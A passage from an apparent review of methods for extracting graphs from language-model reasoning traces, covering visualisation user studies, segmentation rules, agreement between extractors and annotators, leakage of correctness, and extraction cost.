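All three interactive formats were significantly more accurate than plain text, but the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the colours, summaries and buttons, not the graph. None of the differences in time between pairs of formats was significant either. (The published test statistics for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time are identical, so at least two of them are probably copying errors.)

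Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who marked every solution "incorrect" would have scored 90 percent, more than the average in any group. Finding the wrong step is a better test, and the graph group scored 19 points higher on it than the plain-text group.

The solutions also had only four to seven steps and at most one planted error, with none of the abandoned attempts and repeated checks found in long reasoning traces. The experiment shows that a good interface helps people check short, clean solutions. It provides little evidence about traces with hundreds of segments, where the graph would be much larger and would contain the extractor's own mistakes.

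*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide real DeepSeek-R1 traces into four consecutive phases, including exploration and verification, with smaller groups and summaries inside each phase. Readers could explore these as nested blocks or along a timeline. The structure is more like a book's chapters than a graph of which step builds on which.

Felder and colleagues had also tried a diagram of nodes and links, but dropped it after a pilot with four experts. The links crossed in dense traces, and most of the experts preferred a clear reading order.

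In the main study, 18 people each read three traces, one per format. They wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the new displays, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1 for plain text. They also rated the nested blocks as significantly less work. But they were no better at judging whether the answer was right. Of the 18, 17 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with nested blocks, and 16 with the timeline. Reading times didn't differ significantly.

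The problems were too easy to reveal much about finding errors. One asked how many clips someone sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. A reader could solve that without the trace, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit on harder problems.

Raw traces are hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found summaries and explanations of DeepSeek-R1's traces easier to understand than the traces themselves. A short summary might therefore provide some of the benefit people hope to get from a diagram.

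Diagrams become less helpful as they grow. In *Graphionale* (2026), graphs made a model's errors in verbal reasoning easier to notice, but 17.5 percent of the people who used them for those tasks complained about complicated branching. Many of the suggested improvements were to use fewer nodes and shorter chains. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that users rated highly for diagnosing errors in long traces. But when one step influenced many later ones, the links piled up and hid the structure they were supposed to show.

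## How far the extracted segments and relations can be trusted

A diagram of a trace can help its reader only if the extractor cut the text in sensible places and linked the right segments. Neither task has an agreed standard. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi et al., 2026) surveyed how researchers divide reasoning into steps and found no consensus, although cutting at blank lines was the most common choice.

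### One trace, four ways of cutting it

Zhang and colleagues start by splitting the text at blank lines when they build their graphs. Jiang and colleagues split at cue words, as do Banfi and colleagues, and Bogdan and colleagues split at every sentence. Lee and colleagues have a language model split some sentences further. Feng and colleagues have Claude choose both the steps and the links between them in a single request.

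The table shows the results of applying four of these rules to the rectangle trace. The problem statement counts as a node, and the last column is Feng and colleagues' failed-step fraction.

| Cut at | Segments | Nodes | Depth | Failed-step fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "Wait" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Every sentence | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Parts of sentences | 13 | 14 | 7 | 0.43 |

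The trace has no blank lines, so splitting at blank lines leaves it as one segment. Splitting at "Wait" gives two segments, one with the equations and the guess of 5 and 5, and one with everything else. The second segment uses the equations from the first, so the tree is a chain. Each segment contains a failed guess, but the model abandons neither segment as a whole, so the failed-step fraction is 0.

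Cutting at every sentence gives the familiar tree with three guesses as siblings. In the last row, each guess becomes three segments, such as "Try 5 and 5", "25" and "no", and the failed-step fraction rises to 6/14. The model's reasoning is the same in all four rows, so a cutoff that works for one extractor's depths or fractions may be useless for another's.

### Rules that depend on a model's formatting

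Many reasoning models write blank lines between thoughts, which makes blank lines convenient boundaries. But Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that blank lines can also fall inside a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases, so the paper cuts only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. Lee and colleagues use a similar rule for their first, coarse cut, but also require the next paragraph to start with a capital letter.

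The opposite problem occurs when a model rarely writes blank lines. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) tested whether an answer is more likely to be right if the model's uncertainty about it falls at every step. A program cut the traces of four models at blank lines, had each model finish each of its partial traces five times, and measured how much the answers varied. The test needs at least two usable steps. On grade-school mathematics, splitting at blank lines made 14.0 percent of Mistral-7B's traces unusable, compared with none for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

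Cochran examined a sample of 100 Mistral problems and found why some traces were unusable. The prompt had told the models to put each step on its own line, and Mistral did this without leaving blank lines between them. Of the 14 unusable traces in the sample, 13 had fewer than two segments under the blank-line rule, and all 14 had at least two when the program cut at every line break. The median Mistral trace had 2 segments when cut at blank lines and 8 when cut at every line break. For Qwen2.5-7B, the medians were 7 and 25.

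This also distorts comparisons between models. Uncertainty fell at every step in 69 percent of Mistral's usable traces and 56 percent of Qwen's. That is more likely to happen when a trace has only two or three steps, so some of the gap probably comes from formatting.

Cue words have a similar weakness. LCoT2Tree needed a longer list for some models than for others, and Banfi and colleagues made a separate list for each model. They compared their program's cuts with GPT-5 Mini's on 545 traces. The two agreed on 91.5 percent of segments, and in nearly all the mismatches the program had left together text that GPT-5 Mini separated. The agreement is encouraging, but GPT-5 Mini had helped choose the cue words, so it wasn't an independent check. Banfi and colleagues didn't test the cue-word rule on programming tasks.

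Banfi and colleagues first tried to find segment boundaries from sentence embeddings. Their methods included clustering the sentences, searching for the division that made the sentences within each segment most alike, and merging neighbours step by step, but none gave boundaries stable enough to use.

### Language models as segmenters

A language model can recognise a change of direction that no cue word marks, but Wang and colleagues warn that its cuts vary from run to run and that it may rewrite the text while dividing it. They give no measurements. Lee and colleagues encountered this rewriting, as well as single segments of more than 10,000 characters. They therefore make a coarse cut by rule first, and a program later matches the model's segments to the original text.

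They also compared the model's cuts with human ones. In 95.6 percent of the mismatches, one side had split a sentence into more pieces than the other, and in about two thirds of these cases that side was the model. From examples, they judge that such mismatches hardly change the overall graph. This is plausible for finding which premises an answer rests on, but less plausible for node counts or the failed-step fraction, which change whenever a sentence is split.

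### Whether the choice of unit changes the findings

Some findings change little when reasoning traces are split into sentences instead of paragraphs. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted the paragraphs of traces into 17 types, such as generating a hypothesis or checking a result. About 82 percent of paragraphs needed exactly one label. When they repeated the analysis on the sentences of 100 traces, they had 1.63 times as many units, but the main differences between right and wrong traces stayed broadly the same.

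Training is more sensitive. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to write shorter traces. When a trace was too long, the penalty fell mainly on steps that did little to raise the probability of the correct answer. They tried four ways of defining a step:

| Steps cut at | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
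|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.4% | 4,777 | 23.3% | 12,247 |
| Sentences | 79.3% | 1,319 | 21.3% | 4,128 |
| Line breaks | 84.4% | 1,450 | 22.5% | 4,307 |
| Cue words | 85.7% | 1,788 | 23.3% | 5,306 |
| Chunks of about 350 tokens | 86.5% | 1,597 | 23.3% | 4,627 |

With sentences as steps, training made the model less accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that the importance of such small fragments is hard to estimate. Chunks of roughly equal length did best, even though they largely ignore what the text is about. But Li and colleagues had tuned the chunk size, and the lead over cue words is under one point, so the only clear result is that sentences were too small for this purpose.

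### People and extractors compared on the same links

Lee and colleagues report the highest agreement between human annotators, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 for the links and relations in the hand-annotated traces. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance is essential because most pairs of segments have no link, so two people who linked almost nothing would agree on almost every pair. All the annotators had helped create the scheme, and they worked from segments that one of them had cut beforehand, so outsiders would probably agree less.

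The best automatic labeller reached an alpha of 0.68 with the human labels, which is the figure to compare with 0.92. Its F1 score, which counts a link with the wrong relation as an error, was 0.65. But when a person corrected the automatic output for 30 other traces, the F1 score between the original and corrected versions was 0.87.

The two F1 scores differ so much because one compares the extractor's output with a graph a person drew from scratch, and the other compares it with a person's corrected version of that output. The graph of the rectangle trace has 11 links. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an extractor also produces 11 links and 8 of them match. Its F1 score is 8/11, or 0.73. One of the mismatches might link the final check to x+y=10, where the person drawing from scratch linked it to the perimeter in the problem. A person correcting the output may well accept the extractor's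 link. If the corrector accepts two of the three mismatches, deletes the third and adds one missing link, the same output scores 10/11, or 0.91.

Someone correcting the output may also overlook missing links. The score of 0.87 therefore measures how much of the output one reader found acceptable, while 0.65 measures agreement with an independent reading. Lee and colleagues expect annotation from scratch would have given a lower score than 0.87.

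Neither figure includes segmentation errors, because the labeller behind the 0.65 received segments cut by people and the corrector behind the 0.87 could not change the segments. The smaller model that supplied the links for 289 of the traces had an F1 score of only 0.58 in the first test.

### Small samples and missing links

Banfi and colleagues checked 95 pairs of segments from three traces. An author, an outside participant and a Claude model each labelled the pairs, and the majority label matched Llama's in 85.3 percent of cases. Correcting for chance gives Cohen's kappa,

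κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, here about 0.19. The result is 0.82.

That is a good score for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the sample covers some relations much better than others. Banfi and colleagues chose similar numbers of pairs for most of Llama's labels. The majority thought that only 4 of the 76 pairs Llama had linked should be unlinked, and that 3 of the 19 pairs it had left unlinked should have a link.

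An error rate of 3 in 19 could mean many missing links, because a long trace has many pairs of segments and most segments are far apart. If Llama left 1,500 of the 1,891 pairs in an average trace unlinked, that rate would mean about 240 missing links. With so few pairs checked, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 40 percent.

The sample included only one pair that Llama had labelled "repetition". This label matters more than the others because it determines which segments the program merges, and therefore where loops appear. Banfi and colleagues explain that repetition occurs mostly in long traces, which were too expensive to annotate.

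Scores for single links also can't be compared with scores for whole trees. If each link has a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a tree with 7 links has a 48 percent chance of being entirely right, and a tree with 62 links has about a 1 in 700 chance. People judged roughly 80 percent of ReJump structures correct, which is a strong result by this standard, although most of those trees were probably small.

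A single wrong link can also change the measurements a lot. In the rectangle tree, attaching the guess of 6 and 4 to the failed guess before it raises the depth from 5 to 6 and reduces the number of siblings from three to two.

### The same text labelled again

Running an extractor repeatedly shows whether its output is stable. Belkhiter and colleagues had four language models each label the same 1,000 steps five times, giving each step a type such as "verification". Agreement between a model's runs ranged from a kappa of 0.59 for Mixtral-8x22B to 0.80 for GPT-4o. This task is easier than drawing a tree because it doesn't require linking the segments.

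Agreement between different models was lower, from 0.38 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, which Belkhiter and colleagues used for their main experiments, agreed with itself at 0.78 but with GPT-4o at only 0.60. A model can therefore label the same steps consistently while another model labels them differently. Belkhiter and colleagues did not compare the labels with human ones, so we can't tell which model's labels were better.

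Chen and colleagues found that their automatic labels agreed with those of experts at a kappa of 0.81 overall, but at 0.59 when all 17 types counted equally, because agreement was poor on rare types. Some of these rare types, such as working out why an attempt failed, are among the most interesting.

They also checked whether the automatic labels gave the same differences between right and wrong traces as the human labels. For the four types most important to their conclusions, the automatic estimate fell within the interval estimated from the human labels. This is a weak test because all four intervals include zero, so an extractor that found no difference would also have passed.

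### When the extractor also judges the answer

Even a stable and accurate-looking extractor can mislead researchers who use its trees to predict correctness. Suppose one model writes the original rectangle trace, and another writes "Try 8 and 2: 24, yes" in place of the successful guess and answers 8. The two arguments have the same structure. But 8 × 2 is 16, and an extractor that detects the mistake may mark the step as failed, leave it out of a sketch of the solution or give its link a different label. A graph neural network that receives none of the words could then tell the two traces apart. The structure would seem to predict correctness, but only because the extractor had checked the arithmetic.

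This problem is usually called leakage. It's most severe when the extractor has the correct answer, as it does for ReJump's success rate. Banfi and colleagues avoid that form of leakage. GPT-5 Mini grades the steps and answers in their experiments, but the network that predicts correctness doesn't receive the step grades.

An extractor that isn't given the correct answer can still leak a lot about whether the reasoning is correct if it is good at finding mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked language models to identify the wrong steps in solutions to advanced competition problems. Their score combines the share of wrong steps a model catches with the share of correct steps it leaves alone, and random guessing would give about 50. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, three other proprietary models scored between 69.5 and 73.7, and open-weight models scored from roughly 50 to 70. Those prompts explicitly asked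 the models to find errors, so an extractor told only to find links would presumably reveal less, but LCoT2Tree's prompt does ask for steps without errors.

Several designs reduce the risk:

- **Show the extractor less of the trace.** The extractor in CoT2Graph compares two segments at a time. The one in Fang and colleagues' method receives the tree so far and one new segment, so the final answer can't affect where earlier segments go. Both could still react to a mistake in the segments they do receive. CoT2Graph's scale for link strength even reserves 9 and 10 for a segment that follows necessarily from the earlier one. However, the predictor lost little accuracy without the strengths, so they can't explain most of it.
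- **Use a weak extractor.** A model that can't solve the problem has less to give away. It may also draw worse links, as Jaulmes and Alam's small classifier perhaps did.
- **Use fixed rules.** No language model judges the content when ReasonOps labels a new trace, but the method produces no links.
- **Measure links by experiment.** Resampling and attention blocking take the links from the reasoning model's own behaviour.

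Comparing traces of the same question doesn't help with leakage, since the extractor can still find the mistakes in the wrong ones.

A direct test would be to have the extractor label the answer right or wrong and see if the tree predicts correctness better than that label. Researchers could also change one number in a trace, extract again, and check that the tree stays the same. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose judge mostly chose the same trace whether it compared graphs or flat texts. That experiment concerned the quality of correct traces, but it suggests that a judge's assessment of the text can account for much of what a graph seems to add.

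### What extraction costs

The cost depends mostly on how often the extractor calls a language model. The table compares an average CoT2Graph trace of 62 segments with an average QwQ-32B trace on AIME of 456 segments in ReasoningFlow. The table counts only the requests for finding links.

| Design | Requests for n segments | n = 62 | n = 456 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph at once (Feng and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
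| One request per segment (Lee and colleagues) | n | 62 | 456 |
| One request per pair (Banfi and colleagues) | n(n − 1)/2 | 1,891 | 103,740 |

Requests for single segments can still be expensive because each one may repeat much of the trace. Lee and colleagues used about 1.2 billion input tokens for 247,700 segments, or roughly 4,800 tokens per segment. They report a total cost of $2,600, but charging the smaller model's tokens in the second round at its listed price gives at most about $1,430.

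CoT2Graph's requests are short, and software can process many at once. Banfi and colleagues found that labelling time grew with trace length to the power of 1.31, so doubling the length multiplied the time by about 2.5, rather than by four as quadratic growth would. Their 545 traces would still occupy one consumer graphics card for almost 21 hours. They estimate a data-centre card would need about a twentieth of that time, but they did not measure this.

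Training a small model to imitate a larger one can reduce labelling time further. GPT-4o-mini took about 0.85 seconds to label one step for Belkhiter and colleagues, or more than six minutes for an average AIME trace of 469 steps. They used its labels to train a small classifier that sorts steps into only three groups and is fast enough to run while the reasoning model is still writing. The classifier's macro F1 score was 0.82 to 0.83 on new traces of the kind it had trained on. That score measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels, and the classifier will have learned some of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

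### Which models researchers have studied

Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of 2024 and 2025, especially DeepSeek-R1, the smaller models distilled from it, and QwQ-32B. Researchers use these models mainly because they can access the full reasoning. Belkhiter and colleagues left out closed models because many provide only a summary of their reasoning. They name o3 and Claude 3.7 as examples, although Zeng and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both analysed reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tree built from a summary could be badly misleading because the summary may leave out failed branches and repeated checks.

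Lee and colleagues acknowledge that closed and distilled models may behave differently, but they expect similar patterns because the three reasoning models they studied resembled one another. Three models are a small basis for that expectation. Chen and colleagues provide some further support, because several of the patterns they found also appeared in the newer model MiniMax-M2 and in traces from programming competitions, though they found differences in newer models too.

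Cochran found that on grade-school mathematics, uncertainty fell at every step in only 1.3 percent of the traces from the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, too few for a useful comparison. The distilled model wrote longer traces, and a limit of 600 tokens cut many of them short. The number of times uncertainty rose still predicted correctness. A yes-or-no measure of each trace may therefore stop working on a new model even if a graded version still works.
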